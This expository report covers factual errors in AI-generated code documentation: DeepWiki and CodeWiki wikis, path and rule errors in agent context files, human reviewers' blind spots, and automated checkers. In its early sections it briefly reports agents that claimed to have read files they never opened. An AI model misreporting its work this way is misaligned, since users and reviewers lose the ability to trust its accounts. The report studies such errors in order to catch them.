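References to nonexistent code are the easiest errors to prevent by showing the model more of the project. A model that can search the project will find that `addOption` isn't there. *Citation-Grounded Code Comprehension* (2025) reports that ChatGPT hallucinated 45% of the time when answering questions about particular frameworks without their code. It cited files that did not exist and line numbers that were off by 50 to 200 lines. The paper's system retrieves code from the project, checks mechanically that each citation overlaps with it, and had no hallucinations in the evaluation. A model can still pass this check if it cites the right line but misdescribes what the code does.

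Giving the model more code also helps when context is missing, if it is the right code. To describe the returned object correctly, GPT-3.5 Turbo would have needed the object's class and perhaps the other classes that the method uses. In 2024, Kang and colleagues worried about how much text these classes would add to the prompt. A current coding agent can open those files itself, but the agents in the overclaiming study often left files unopened.

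A model can also have the code it needs and misread it. Adding more files to the prompt gives the model no new information about the misread lines, but a stronger model may read them correctly, and a test can show that the method returns NaN.

Intent is the hardest thing to recover from code. Guelman and colleagues give the example of `setFixedInput`, a three-line method that stores a true-or-false value. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote that it sets whether the input is fixed, which only rephrases the name. According to the original comment, the value controls how the program handles an unknown key. The program returns −1 if the value is false, and runs faster but gives an "undefined" result if it is true.

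An agent could find the −1 by opening the code that uses the stored value. It could not find "undefined" this way, because running the code would always give a definite result. "Undefined" means that other programmers should not rely on that result, since the developers may change it. A model can learn this only from something the developers wrote or said. Similarly, an agent could try every compression method for the 7z setting and list those that work today, but it would still not know which ones the developers intend to support.

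The difference between what code does and what its maintainer intended matters most when the code has a bug. Suppose trackfold's maintainer meant `--gap` to be a distance in metres, but a mistake in the code makes it work in feet. A model that reads the code perfectly will write that the option takes feet. That comment will match the code and pass any test based on the code, but it will make the bug look intentional.

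## Errors in generated READMEs, wikis and agent instruction files

Unlike a comment on one piece of code, a README or wiki describes a whole project, so a model writing one has to decide which files matter and what the program offers its users. It can get both wrong even if it reads every file correctly. Context files for coding agents are shorter than wikis but cover many of the same topics: where things are, how the parts fit together and what rules apply.

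### How a wiki generator works

DeepWiki is a website run by Cognition, the company that makes the coding agent Devin. Replacing "github" with "deepwiki" in the address of a public repository opens generated pages about that repository, with diagrams and links to the source code. The site has indexed 1.4 million repositories, according to ZenML's *Auto-Generated Codebase Documentation and Intelligence at Scale* (2026), a summary of a Cognition talk. CodeWiki is an open-source program that does a similar job, and Hoang, Le-Anh and colleagues (2025) describe its steps in *CodeWiki*.

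CodeWiki first parses the source code to find its functions and classes and which of them call or import others. It then divides the project into modules, using only the names of these components because the full code would take up too much space. An agent writes a page for each of the smallest modules. It can read all the module's code, follow its links to other parts of the project, and hand parts of a complex module to other agents. Finally, a model writes the pages for larger modules and the project overview from the pages below them.

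Before writing its pages, DeepWiki scores files by features such as their folder and change history, groups related files, and writes a table of contents. It then writes the pages in parallel. In the newer of its two versions, an agent makes more of these choices and can ask for extra files.

Errors can start in the wiki's plan, which may cover only certain folders. Devin's documentation calls this "the classic large repository problem". The overview is then factually wrong if it presents an incomplete list of features as complete. An agent writing a single page may misread the code or, like the agents in the overclaiming study, claim to have read files it never opened. Pages written separately may contradict each other. The model also writes the overview mainly from other generated pages, and according to ZenML's summary, errors accumulate when a model summarises summaries.

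A claim can also change its meaning when one page is summarized to write another. Suppose that trackfold's repository contains a half-written reader for KML, a map format, which no command uses yet. The page for that file correctly explains that the code parses KML tracks. The page about input formats, written from that page, lists GPX and KML as supported. The overview then tells users to convert their KML files with trackfold. Each page is a reasonable summary of the one before, but the overview is wrong because users can't yet run the KML code through any command.

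### The Codebook extension

Codebook is a spell checker for code that works inside several text editors. In *DeepWiki and the loss of control*, its maintainer describes finding a DeepWiki wiki about the project. The wiki presented an extension for the VS Code editor as the main way to install Codebook, but Codebook had no working VS Code extension.

The maintainer complained on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers. Somebody who seemed to work on DeepWiki replied that the extension's code was in the repository. This was correct, because the maintainer had started an extension and kept the unfinished code there. But the extension did not work, the maintainer had never published it in VS Code's marketplace, and Codebook's main documentation did not mention it. The extension's folder did have its own README with installation instructions, so both the README and the code could have misled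 the generator.

Someone reading the code can tell that the repository contains a VS Code extension, but not whether users can install Codebook in VS Code. That depends on whether the extension is in the marketplace, it works, and the maintainer has decided to support it. A person who knew the project would also have noticed that the main documentation didn't mention VS Code.

The maintainer also complained more broadly about losing control over what users are told. Few users look through source folders, so unfinished code seldom misled anyone, and a curious user could ask on the project's issue tracker. A public wiki makes the same code visible to search engines. The maintainer wants such sites to ask projects for permission and show them the pages before publication. Chatbots worry the maintainer less, because a wrong answer there misleads only one person. The maintainer also found at least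 one small factual error in every text section examined, but gives details only of the extension.

DeepWiki lets maintainers partly correct such errors by adding a file named `.devin/wiki.json` with notes for the generator. A note that the extension is unfinished would supply the missing fact. But maintainers have to know that the wiki exists, and the file must list every page the wiki should have, up to 30 for most users, because it replaces the automatic plan.

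### What other maintainers report

Errors in generated wikis can create work for maintainers. In *Important Consideration*, a maintainer of many packages for OpenWrt, an operating system for routers, says several users had reported "bugs" when packages did not behave as DeepWiki described. The errors included wrong descriptions of configuration options and commands, and wrong assumptions about how a package works with OpenWrt. The maintainer also complains that DeepWiki doesn't update a wiki when the repository changes, but still finds it very useful for getting an overview, and later adds that OpenWrt's official documentation is often outdated or missing.

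In *AI-Generated Documentation(Deepwiki) + Julia*, the developer of StreamSampling.jl, a Julia package, similarly found DeepWiki's general description acceptable but said that many details that weren't already in the package's own documentation were wrong. The developer dismissed one diagram, apparently about memory and time efficiency, as nonsense. Another participant pointed out that DeepWiki had no basis for such a diagram because it can't run code and measure it. The same participant had asked DeepWiki how to use a statistical method in Turing, another Julia package, and the answer looked fine at first glance.

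Other reports contain less evidence. A post on a Scala forum, *"AI" slop claiming to be "documentation"*, calls most details in the wiki for the Scala 3 compiler "plain wrong". Someone asked for an example that could be verified against the source code, but got no answer in the thread. In *AI-generated OpenRefine documentation on DeepWiki*, a user of OpenRefine, a data-cleaning program, recalls that DeepWiki's question-answering agent wasn't much help but gave no wrong information. That user had not compared the wiki with the official documentation.

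These reports don't give an error rate, and neither does the forum moderator's observation about missing licence files. If just 1% of DeepWiki's 1.4 million repositories had a serious error in their wikis, 14,000 projects would have grounds to complain. Cognition has rebuilt the system, so older complaints may not apply to the current version.

### Scores for factual consistency

*Remember Your Trace* measures how well documentation from its own system, MemDocAgent, and several others matches the source code of 20 Python projects. GPT-4o-mini split the generated text into single claims, leaving out headings, folder trees, code and diagrams. Claude Haiku 4.5 compared each claim with source code and labelled it consistent, inconsistent or irrelevant. For a claim about one function, Claude was given that function and the code it depends on. For a claim in a project overview, a program found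 the files containing the components the claim named.

The consistency score is the number of consistent claims divided by the number of consistent and inconsistent claims together.

| System | Documents | With Qwen3-Coder | With GPT-5-mini | As its maker supplies it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWiki | 404 | | | 81.5% |
| Claude Code (`/init` command) | 20 | | | 84.5% |
| CodeWiki | 80 | 90.6% | 84.7% | |
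| DocAgent | 3,198 | 90.0% | 89.8% | |
| RepoAgent | 3,650 | 91.0% | 89.8% | |
| MemDocAgent | 3,323 | 96.8% | 98.3% | |

At face value, nearly one in five of DeepWiki's checkable claims conflicts with the code. The true share could be lower, because the judge had no label for "not enough evidence" and could have marked a correct claim as inconsistent if it depended on a file the judge didn't receive. The score can also miss errors. For example, a statement that Codebook has a VS Code extension might pass because the code for one exists.

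The systems also describe different levels of a project. DocAgent and RepoAgent describe single functions and classes, while DeepWiki and CodeWiki describe larger parts, where each claim may depend on many files. MemDocAgent does both, and its output at each level can be compared using a related score that also penalises irrelevant claims. With Qwen3-Coder, this score fell from 0.96 for functions and classes to 0.90 for modules and 0.88 for project overviews. With GPT-5-mini, it was 0.97, 0.92 and 0.96, so overviews are not always the least accurate.

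MemDocAgent probably does better partly because it documents each piece of code after the code it depends on, keeps the earlier descriptions in a shared memory, and checks each new draft against them. In the other systems' output, an average of 13% of pairs of documents about linked code contradicted each other, again as measured with Claude Haiku 4.5. MemDocAgent's rate was about three quarters lower. At least one of two contradictory documents must be wrong, but documents that agree can still repeat the same mistake.

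The quality scores that Hoang and colleagues give generated wikis measure coverage of a project's official documentation, not accuracy. They had models turn the documentation into a list of requirements, then had other models decide whether the wiki covered each one. Averaged over seven projects, CodeWiki scored 68.79% and DeepWiki 64.06%, which doesn't mean that 36% of DeepWiki's content is false. For OpenHands, a coding agent, CodeWiki covered 59 of 67 requirements and DeepWiki 54.

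### File paths in context files

The most detailed evidence on agent instruction files comes from Ghimire and Damian, who checked 41,090 mentions of files or folders in such files from 3,346 open-source projects. A program extracted the paths and looked for them in each repository as it stood in early 2026. It did the same for the projects' READMEs.

The extraction program picked up anything that looked like a path, including placeholders and folders that a user is supposed to create. The researchers therefore checked 300 of the missing paths by hand and used the share of real errors to correct the raw rates.

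| | Context files | READMEs |
|---|---|---|
| Path claims | 41,090 | 1,857 |
| Not found | 5.3% | 12.2% |
| Real errors in the hand-checked sample | 76 of 180 (42%) | 35 of 120 (29%) |
| Estimated error rate per claim | 2.2% | 3.5% |

About 98% of the paths in context files were correct. Ghimire and Damian treat context files and READMEs as similar, because the README estimate is uncertain and the gap narrows slightly in projects where both contain paths.

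Some of the wrong paths had never existed, including folders from a planned layout that nobody built, files that seemed to be invented, and names with the wrong capitalization, such as `skill.md` for `SKILL.md`. In 27 of the 76 real errors in context files, a file with the same name existed elsewhere in the repository, which suggests that somebody had moved the file.

Paths also went stale, but not often during the study's short period. Of 44,732 path claims that were correct when written, 2.6% became false over a typical follow-up of 1.7 months. Somebody removed or corrected 61% of these, most often in the same commit that moved or deleted the file. Stale paths that weren't fixed in that commit tended to remain, and those still present when the study ended had been wrong for a median of 59 days.

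### Rules that the code already breaks

Context files also contain dependency rules about which parts of a program may import which others, such as "Do not import MUI", where MUI is a library of buttons and other interface parts. Ghimire and Damian found 184 rules that they could check. Claude Opus 5.5 translated each rule into a form that a program could test, and a researcher reviewed every translation. An ordinary program then compared the rules with the import statements in the code.

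The code already broke at least 33 of the 184 rules (18%) on the day they were written. The true number is probably higher, because the program missed violations of five rules in a sample of 40 that seemed to hold. For 26 of the 33 rules, all the offending imports were older than the project's first context file. Only four rules held at first and showed violations later.

Ghimire and Damian conclude that context files are good maps but less reliable rulebooks, because the rules often describe the architecture a team wants. The file with the MUI rule also includes a note that the team is "actively removing" the library. The code had 132 imports that broke the rule when the rule was written, and 74 at the end of the study. That rule is an instruction for new code, so it would be unfair to call it a factual error. But another project's file has a rule against importing `encoding/json`, a standard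 Go package, in business code. The code had 107 such imports both when the rule appeared and at the end of the study. A reader who took this rule as a description of the code would be wrong. The 18% is therefore a rate of mismatches between rules and code, some of which are factual errors.

### Whether a model wrote the file

Only about a quarter of the context files carry a visible trace of an agent, such as a line naming Claude as co-author, so none of these figures is an error rate for language models. The program failed to find 4.9% of paths in the files with a trace and 5.5% in the rest. The researchers did not estimate how many of the missing paths in each group were real errors, so the small difference may mean nothing.

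The groups also don't separate models from people. A developer can paste in text from a chatbot without leaving a trace, and an agent can commit a file that a person dictated. Other people and agents may then have edited either file for months. Hidden use of models would make the two groups look more alike than they are. Of the 33 rules that the code already broke, 24 came from commits without a trace, roughly as expected given that most files have none.

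### Stale names and the human baseline

Treude and Baltes (2026), in *Context Rot in AI-Assisted Software Development*, looked for a different fault in context files: names of functions, files and other code elements that no longer existed. They call the gradual loss of accuracy "context rot". *Codified Context* (2026) describes at least two occasions when outdated documents led agents to write code that conflicted with recent changes.

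Treude and Baltes used DOCER, an existing tool for checking READMEs and wikis, on 612 agent instruction files from 356 repositories. DOCER searches a document for anything that looks like a name from source code. It counts a name as stale if the name was in the source code when the instruction file first appeared but is no longer there. The instruction file for the workflow tool Dagu, for example, still mentioned the function `runDAGs`, which had apparently been renamed.

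The tool flagged at least one name as stale in 23.0% of the repositories, but it flagged only 230 of 18,048 names (1.27%) overall. Half of the affected repositories had just one flagged name. One of the researchers checked 50 of the 230 and judged 32 to be stale, 12 to be false alarms and 6 to be unclear. If the same proportion holds for the rest, about 0.8% of all the names were stale.

The study can't detect invented names. DOCER extracted 29,454 possible names and discarded more than 11,000 because they were not in the source code at the start. Most were probably ordinary words or placeholders, but DOCER would also have discarded a function that a model had made up. It also misses names that were added to the file later and then became stale. The results therefore cover only one kind of error in context files.

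Documentation written by people also goes out of date. Tan, Wagner and Treude (2022), in *Detecting Outdated Code Element References in Software Repository Documentation*, introduced DOCER, a tool that finds outdated names of code elements. They ran it on the READMEs and wikis of GitHub's most popular projects as listed in June 2022, when people still wrote nearly all documentation. At least one outdated name appeared in 28.9% of the projects, and 3.9% of all the names were outdated. These names had been out of date for an average of 4.7 years. They also checked the full history of 800 of the projects and found that 82.3% had contained an outdated name at some point.

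A smaller share of Google's own projects, 5.4%, had an outdated name. Tan and colleagues suggest that this is because Google's projects are generally smaller. The tool's results contain some false alarms. The researchers reported likely errors to 15 Google projects. Four agreed, four called the report a false alarm and seven had not replied.

The figures of 1.27% and 3.9% don't show that context files are more accurate than human documentation. The outdated names in the popular projects had been wrong, on average, for longer than context files have existed. The studies also measured from different starting points. Tan and colleagues compared the current code with the code at the document's last update, while Treude and Baltes started from the context file's first version. The rates per project are also hard to compare, because the popular projects had about 220 checkable names each and the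 repositories with context files had about 50. The 2022 figures do show that an outdated name in a README is not a sign that a model wrote it.

### Why locations are easier than rules and features

File paths are among the easiest claims to get right, because an agent can list every file in a repository with one command and copy the names exactly. A developer who moves a folder can also search the documents for its old name. If a path is wrong, the next agent that tries to open it gets an error message. Ghimire and Damian suggest that such visible failures may help explain why people and agents keep paths up to date.

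A rule such as "the interface never imports database code" is harder to verify because it covers every file in the interface. If each of 500 files has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of containing a forbidden import, the probability that at least one does is 1 − 0.999^500, or about 39%. Opening a few files will usually turn up nothing. A false rule also causes no visible failure unless the team has an automatic check for it.

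A claim about a supported feature may depend on facts that are not in the code, as the Codebook case shows. A generator that reads more files may even find more abandoned experiments to describe as features. Nobody has measured how often generated READMEs and wikis get supported features wrong, so the evidence for this kind of error is weaker than for errors in paths and rules.

Maintainers can supply some of the missing facts. Ghimire and Damian recommend that a rule describing a goal also name the current exceptions and the direction of change, as the MUI file partly does. A similar note in Codebook's extension folder, marking the extension as unfinished and unpublished, could have led DeepWiki's generator to leave the extension out of the installation instructions.

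## What human reviewers catch and miss

Reviewers who rely on careful reading alone often miss false sentences, because a model writes them in the same style as true ones. To catch these errors, reviewers have to compare each claim with its source of truth.

### Checking one claim at a time

Suppose that a model adds this passage to the trackfold README:

> `trackfold rides/ --out summer.geojson` joins every track in a folder. trackfold skips empty files and sorts the tracks by start time. It never changes your original files.

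The reviewer splits the passage into claims, since one sentence can contain both true and false ones. For each claim, the reviewer decides what evidence would show whether it is true, checks that evidence and writes down the result.

| Claim | How the reviewer settles it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The command accepts a folder | Run it | True |
| `--out` names the output file | Run it | True |
| trackfold skips empty files | Add an empty file and run it | True |
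| Tracks appear in order of start time | Run it on files whose names and start times are in opposite orders | False: the program sorts by file name |
| It never changes the original files | Read the code that writes the output | False: it overwrites an input file if `--out` has the same name |

The claim about track order could easily pass a careless test. The maintainer's own file names begin with the date, so sorting by name or by start time gives the same result. Running the command on those files would seem to confirm the claim. A useful test would give a different result if the claim were false.

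Reviewers will be unable to decide whether some claims are correct, and they should record those claims as undecided instead of passing them. This often happens when the evidence is outside the text and code they have. In a study by Liu and colleagues, annotators could not decide about more than 40% of the generated review comments from two of the three models.

### Who can see which errors

Nobody appears to have given the same generated document to different kinds of readers and compared the errors they found. A reader's knowledge still suggests which errors they are likely to catch.

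| Reader | Likely to catch | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| The software's author | Unfinished features, wrong intent | Installation steps that already work on the author's computer |
| Another developer | Invented functions, misread code | Whether the project supports a feature that exists in the code |
| A technical writer | Missing warnings, pages that contradict each other | A false statement that is clear and consistent |
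| A lawyer | Wrong licence terms, conflicting licences | Copied code that nobody has mentioned |
| A newcomer | Commands that fail, missing steps | Anything the newcomer doesn't try |

Codebook's maintainer spotted DeepWiki's false claim about the VS Code extension, which another developer might have accepted after finding the code. Technical writers look for other kinds of problems. The writer who graded answers for de Souza and colleagues took off points for a missing privacy reminder, which a reviewer could not have noticed by checking the answer against the code.

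Newcomers run into errors when they follow the instructions, but they may not know what has gone wrong. The OpenWrt users who trusted DeepWiki blamed the packages for errors in DeepWiki's documentation.

### Errors that programmers missed in ChatGPT's answers

*Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues, 2023), the best-known experiment on this question, dates from the first months of ChatGPT. It tested the free version, based on GPT-3.5, on 517 programming questions from Stack Overflow and compared the answers with the accepted human answers, official documentation and other sources. It found incorrect information in 52% of ChatGPT's answers. The rate was 58% for the least viewed questions and 45% for the most viewed, as one would expect if models are less reliable on rarely discussed subjects.

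Twelve people, mostly students with at least three years of programming experience, then judged a sample of the answers. For each question, they saw ChatGPT's answer and a human answer in the same format and in random order. They could search the web and run code, but they couldn't look up the question on Stack Overflow or ask ChatGPT. ChatGPT answered five of the eight questions incorrectly.

Participants in a study by Kabir and colleagues failed to recognise ChatGPT's wrong answers 39% of the time, a rough estimate based on fewer than 60 judgements. In interviews, seven participants said that ChatGPT's logical explanations and thorough, readable solutions had made them believe a wrong answer. Six blamed their own lack of expertise, although the researchers found no significant relation between familiarity with a topic and missed errors. Participants had particular trouble when checking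 an answer meant running code or going through long documentation.

Reviewers preferred ChatGPT's answer 35% of the time, and 77% of the ChatGPT answers they preferred were wrong. The 77% figure is high partly because ChatGPT was wrong on most of the questions chosen for the study.

Lack of time probably explains some of the misses. Participants had 20 minutes and got through about five questions, which left roughly two minutes per answer. The researchers spent about 216 person-hours labelling the 517 answers, or 25 minutes each, though they were also recording faults such as repetition. An employee who approves a generated page between meetings is closer to the participants' situation.

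### Wrong claims are harder to judge than right ones

ChatGPT's answers have improved greatly since 2023, but people may not have become better at checking them. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) asked 86 Python programmers to judge assertions, which are lines of code that specify what must be true of a function's result. An assertion is more formal than a sentence in a README, but checking either one means deciding whether a claim matches the code it describes.

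Participants recognised 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, which is about chance. Their confidence was about four out of five whether or not they were right. Experience, skill in Python and use of language models did not predict accuracy.

The largest gap was for a function named `common`, which returns the values two lists share, without repeats. One incorrect assertion kept the repeated values from the first list. For the lists [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], the function returns [1], but the assertion requires [1, 1]. Only 10% of participants noticed that this assertion was wrong, while 92% recognised the correct assertion for the same function. The mistake shows only in examples with a repeated number.

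Programmers took 123 seconds on average to reject an incorrect assertion and 97 seconds to wrongly accept one. Kaufman and colleagues also watched ten other programmers think aloud through 50 judgements. The programmers relied at least partly on intuition in 12 of these, which included seven of the 11 mistakes. They did better when they could match each part of the assertion with a part of the function's description. The sample is small, but it supports checking a passage claim by claim instead of judging whether the whole seems right.

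Some of the assertions came with a short explanation in English. Explanations did not improve accuracy overall, even when they were exact. When an explanation was vague, meaning it left out a condition, 54% of judgements were correct, a lower share than with exact explanations. Yet participants were more confident with vague explanations than with none. A vague sentence in a README could have the same effect on someone reading the code beside it.

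Li, Treude and Turel (2025) found in *Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter?* that whether an AI's solution included generated comments affected how closely 173 programmers followed it. The programmers' expertise made no difference. The experiment measured adoption and did not check whether the comments were true.

### Does confident wording hide errors?

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of tone in *Critical or Compliant?*. They showed each of 800 people one explanation of a model's moral judgement about a picture and a short text. Some explanations were sound. In others, the researchers had left out a step, added a contradiction or invented a detail. They also varied the wording from hedged ("might") to certain ("without doubt"), then asked participants whether the reasoning contained an error.

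People reported an error in 50.4% of the hedged explanations, 47.0% of the neutral ones and 40.5% of the confident ones. These percentages seem to include the sound explanations, so they combine false alarms with correct detections. People wrongly reported an error in 15.5% of the sound explanations, and confident wording may have made them less willing to report any error, whether or not there was one. The effect of tone remained in a statistical analysis that controlled for the type of error.

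The type of error mattered more than the tone. People noticed 69% of the contradictions and 66% of the invented details, but only 39% of the omissions. Omissions are harder to notice because nothing on the page shows them, so the reader has to know what should be there. The participants were online workers judging moral questions, so the percentages don't apply to software. But omissions are probably hard to notice in software documentation too, because a README that leaves out a warning about overwritten files has no sentence that looks wrong.

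Documentation normally states everything plainly, and *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) explains that readers take plain statements as confident ones. "The default is five metres" therefore sounds certain even without a word like "definitely". Asking a model to hedge would help only if it hedged the doubtful claims and stated the others plainly.

### What reviewers say they do with a model's work

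Knowing that a model wrote something could make reviewers more careful. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 239 software practitioners in 31 countries, most of whom had reviewed at least ten AI-written pull requests. Respondents answered matching questions about pull requests from people and from AI.

| Answer | Work by people | Work by AI |
|---|---|---|
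| High or very high initial trust | 52.7% | 15.5% |
| Approve mainly because tests cover the risky behaviour | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| Approve mainly after reasoning through the critical cases | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Block the change if part of it remains uncertain | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| Stop and ask for more information if nobody clearly owns the change | 14.6% | 29.3% |

Respondents also ranked eight review activities by the time they take. For AI-generated work, running the code moved up the ranking and understanding the purpose from the written description moved down. One respondent wrote, "I don't trust LLM-generated evidence, only code." Distrusting a generated description is sensible because it may repeat a mistake in the code it describes.

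Of the 158 respondents who found AI's work harder to approve, 40.5% said it missed the project's context and constraints, which was the most common explanation, and 29.1% mentioned code that looks right but is wrong. Respondents could give several explanations. But 35% of all respondents trusted AI's work as much as people's or more.

These answers describe what people believe they do. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment by Singh and others in which 385 developers accepted or rejected small code changes labelled as human or AI work. The label had no clear effect on their decisions, but they accepted more of the wrong changes when the code was complex.

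Reviewers may also relax with practice. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of pull requests from coding agents. As they gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and the effort they put into line comments fell by 22%. Approval of human-written pull requests in the same projects declined over the same period. The study did not check whether the approved changes were correct, so some of the extra approvals may have been deserved. Still, the pattern is the opposite of the growing caution the survey might suggest.

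### "Looks AI to me"

Maintainers of popular projects now reject many contributions as "slop", a word for low-quality generated material. Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, searched 10,000 GitHub projects and found 1,786 pull requests that maintainers had called slop or something similar. They came from just 76 projects, two of which accounted for 42% of them. Half of the rejected pull requests were closed within about six and a half hours.

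The researchers sorted the reasons that maintainers gave in the discussions. A pull request could have more than one.

| Maintainer's reason | Pull requests |
|---|---|
| None given | 439 |
| It broke the project's AI policy | 141 |
| The change made no sense to the maintainer | 122 |
| It looked AI-generated, with no other reason | 117 |
| The change had no value | 92 |
| It broke other contribution guidelines | 88 |
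| The author's profile was suspicious | 82 |
| It duplicated another pull request | 76 |
| It lacked evidence of testing | 67 |
| The fix did not solve the problem | 64 |
| The changes contradicted each other or the description | 49 |

Bots gave "looks AI" as the reason for another 54. The paper describes unexplained rejections as the majority, but 439 is only about a quarter of the total. Few of these reasons concern whether a particular statement is true, though the failed fixes and the contradictions come closest.

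Explicit distrust of AI seems less common in other samples. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) found it in 1.8% of rejections, while 38.8% had no explanation. Some of the unexplained rejections may also have been due to distrust, so neither study gives a reliable rate.

Maintainers have a good reason to use quick signs when judging submissions. *You can contribute if you* (2026) explains that AI has made plausible pull requests easy to produce, but maintainers still have to do the work of evaluating them. All 34 projects in the paper that allow AI under conditions cite correctness and require contributors to understand what they submit. Several accept generated code but require contributors to write the description themselves. Other policies are based on how the code looks. According to *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (2026), the maintainer of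 the game Mindustry threatens to block anyone who submits a lot of code that is "obviously written by AI".

Rejecting a contribution because of its style may save time, but style is a poor guide to accuracy. Kabir's participants could tell which of two answers came from ChatGPT 81% of the time, mainly from its formal language, structure and length, but they recognised wrong answers only 61% of the time. If they had rejected everything that sounded like ChatGPT, they would have lost many good answers, since 48% of its answers in the full study contained no error.

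Reviewers also can't tell from style which sentence to correct. All five claims in the trackfold passage sound alike, but three are true and two are false. A contributor can make generated text sound casual without checking any of it, and a careful person may write formally.

A model's work is harder to recognise when the sample is short and there is nothing to compare it with. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a 2024 laboratory study in which 28 developers could not reliably recognise machine-generated code. According to Rahman and colleagues, telling the developers where the code came from increased some kinds of checking and improved performance. Labelling work as machine-generated may therefore prompt a reviewer to look more closely, although the label doesn't show whether any claim is correct. In the slop study, only 14% of authors had disclosed their use of AI from the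 start.

### When reviewers disagree

Two careful people can judge the same text differently. When Kabir and Udo-Imeh first labelled 20 answers independently, their agreement was 0.45 on Fleiss's kappa, a scale on which 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. They then discussed their differences, merged overlapping categories and clarified definitions. Their agreement rose to 0.83 on 20 new answers.

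Much of the early disagreement was therefore about the categories, and a documentation team can expect the same. Its reviewers should agree before they start whether an incomplete list is an error and whether a deprecated command counts as false. Some disagreement remains even among specialists. Kang and colleagues' labels of generated comments matched the agreed verdict in 87% of the cases examined.

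Reviewers can agree and still be wrong. If two independent reviewers each have a 90% chance of accepting the false claim about `common`, both will accept it 81% of the time. A second reviewer is likely to help more if they have different knowledge or run a different test than if they read the same lines in the same way.

### Does human-written text get better checking?

A fair objection is that nobody applies such a strict procedure to documentation written by people. Much human-written text is wrong when it appears and stays wrong. In *An Empirical Study of Obsolete Answers on Stack Overflow*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2019) estimated that 58.4% of the site's obsolete answers were already obsolete when posted. Only 20.5% of the obsolete answers were ever updated.

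People also make factual errors in documentation, and checking it claim by claim works equally well whether a person or a model wrote it. But a person who writes an install command has often just used it, and a maintainer who describes a feature usually knows whether it is finished. With generated text, the reviewer may be the first person to consider whether a claim is true, and there may be nobody who can explain why it is there.

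### What to check first

Few reviewers have time to check everything. In a pilot for the assertion experiment, participants began to lose focus after ten items. In the main experiment, they took a little over two minutes per item. At that rate, checking a README with 40 claims would take about an hour and a half.

The reviewer should therefore begin where a minute of checking prevents the most harm. Let *p* be the chance that a claim is false, *d* the chance that the check reveals this, *c* the cost if nobody notices, and *t* the time the check takes. The expected saving per minute is

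*p* × *d* × *c* / *t*

The figures below are invented, but the order would survive fairly large changes to them.

| Claim | Chance it is false | Chance the check reveals it | Hours lost if nobody notices | Minutes to check | Hours saved per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The licence | 5% | 90% | 200 | 2 | 4.5 |
| The package name | 5% | 90% | 20 | 1 | 0.9 |
| "Never changes your original files" | 5% | 50% | 100 | 20 | 0.13 |
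| The order of the tracks | 10% | 80% | 5 | 10 | 0.04 |
| The name of the `--out` option | 1% | 90% | 1 | 1 | 0.01 |

Licences and package names are worth checking first because mistakes in them can do a lot of harm and a reviewer can usually look them up in minutes. Claims about deleting data, overwriting files and security come next, because they take longer to check but can cause serious damage if they are wrong. The maintainer should confirm the list of supported features, since the code may not show which ones are finished. Ordinary descriptions of behaviour can wait, and style can come last.

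Reviewers need a separate pass to find omissions, because checking the sentences on the page won't reveal them. The reviewer can write down what a new user needs to know, including what could destroy data, before reading the document again. A newcomer who follows the instructions on a clean computer will find other gaps.

Errors cluster, so finding one, such as a wrong package name, is a reason to change the review order and check the rest of that file before moving on to the next.

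## Checking documentation with tests, scanners and models

A program can check thousands of claims in the time a reviewer needs for one README, but somebody still has to read its alarms. Precision and recall measure how well such a checker works. Precision is the share of its alarms that point to real errors, and recall is the share of the real errors that it finds. If a wiki contains 20 false claims and a checker raises 16 alarms, 12 of them correct, its precision is 75% and its recall is 60%. Precision is easier to measure because researchers only have to inspect the alarms, while for recall they also have to know about the errors that the checker missed.

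### Looking names up

The simplest checkers take a name from the text and look for what it refers to. They need almost no compute and no language model.

| Claim | Lookup | An error that still passes |
|---|---|---|
| A file path | Search the repository | The file exists but does something else |
| A package name | Query the registry | The package belongs to another project |
| A function or option | Search the code | The function is in unfinished code, or the default is wrong |
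| A link | Request the address | The page describes an older version |
| A licence | Scan the LICENSE file | The project includes code under another licence |

A licence scanner compares files with known licence texts, so it can show that a README names MIT while the LICENSE file contains the GPL, or that the LICENSE file is missing. But Wolter and colleagues found that scanners miss some licences.

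Picking names out of ordinary prose can be harder than looking them up. Baek and colleagues ran DOCER, the tool for finding outdated names, on 6,000 recent changes to six popular projects. It found no real errors and raised two or three false alarms (the paper gives both numbers). In one, DOCER matched a deleted estimate of "20 GB" of memory to an unrelated entry about the size of a model.

Static analysers can check the code examples in documentation without running them. Miranda-Pena and colleagues tested several static methods, including the analysers Mypy and Pyright, on Python code written by language models. The methods detected between 14% and 85% of invented library features, depending on the model and the set of tasks. In hand-checked samples from the three sets of tasks, Mypy and Pyright together flagged 57%, 19% and 23% of the invented features, but only 38%, 4% and 10% for the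 right reason.

The researchers estimated that even a much better static analyser could catch only 48.5% to 77% of such inventions, partly because libraries' descriptions of their own functions are incomplete. For example, one NumPy function accepts only a one-dimensional list, but its type description omits that rule, so the analysers accept a list of pairs.

### Running tests written from the documentation

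A lookup can confirm that a function exists, but to find out what it does somebody has to read it or run it. Kang and colleagues propose "document testing", in which a language model turns a comment into tests and a program runs them:

1. The model receives the comment and the method's name and inputs. It doesn't see the method's code, which could influence the tests. It also gets some example tests and the information it needs to call the method.
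2. It lists the testable statements in the comment, each in the form "when this happens, the method does that".
3. It writes three tests for each statement.
4. A program adds the tests to the project and runs them, ignoring any that don't compile.
5. The comment's score is the number of passes minus a weight times the number of failures.

In one case, a generated comment stated that a method returns `null` if it doesn't recognise a column. The model wrote a test that requested a column named "UnknownCol", and the method threw an exception instead. A developer can then see which statement is false and has a test that proves it.

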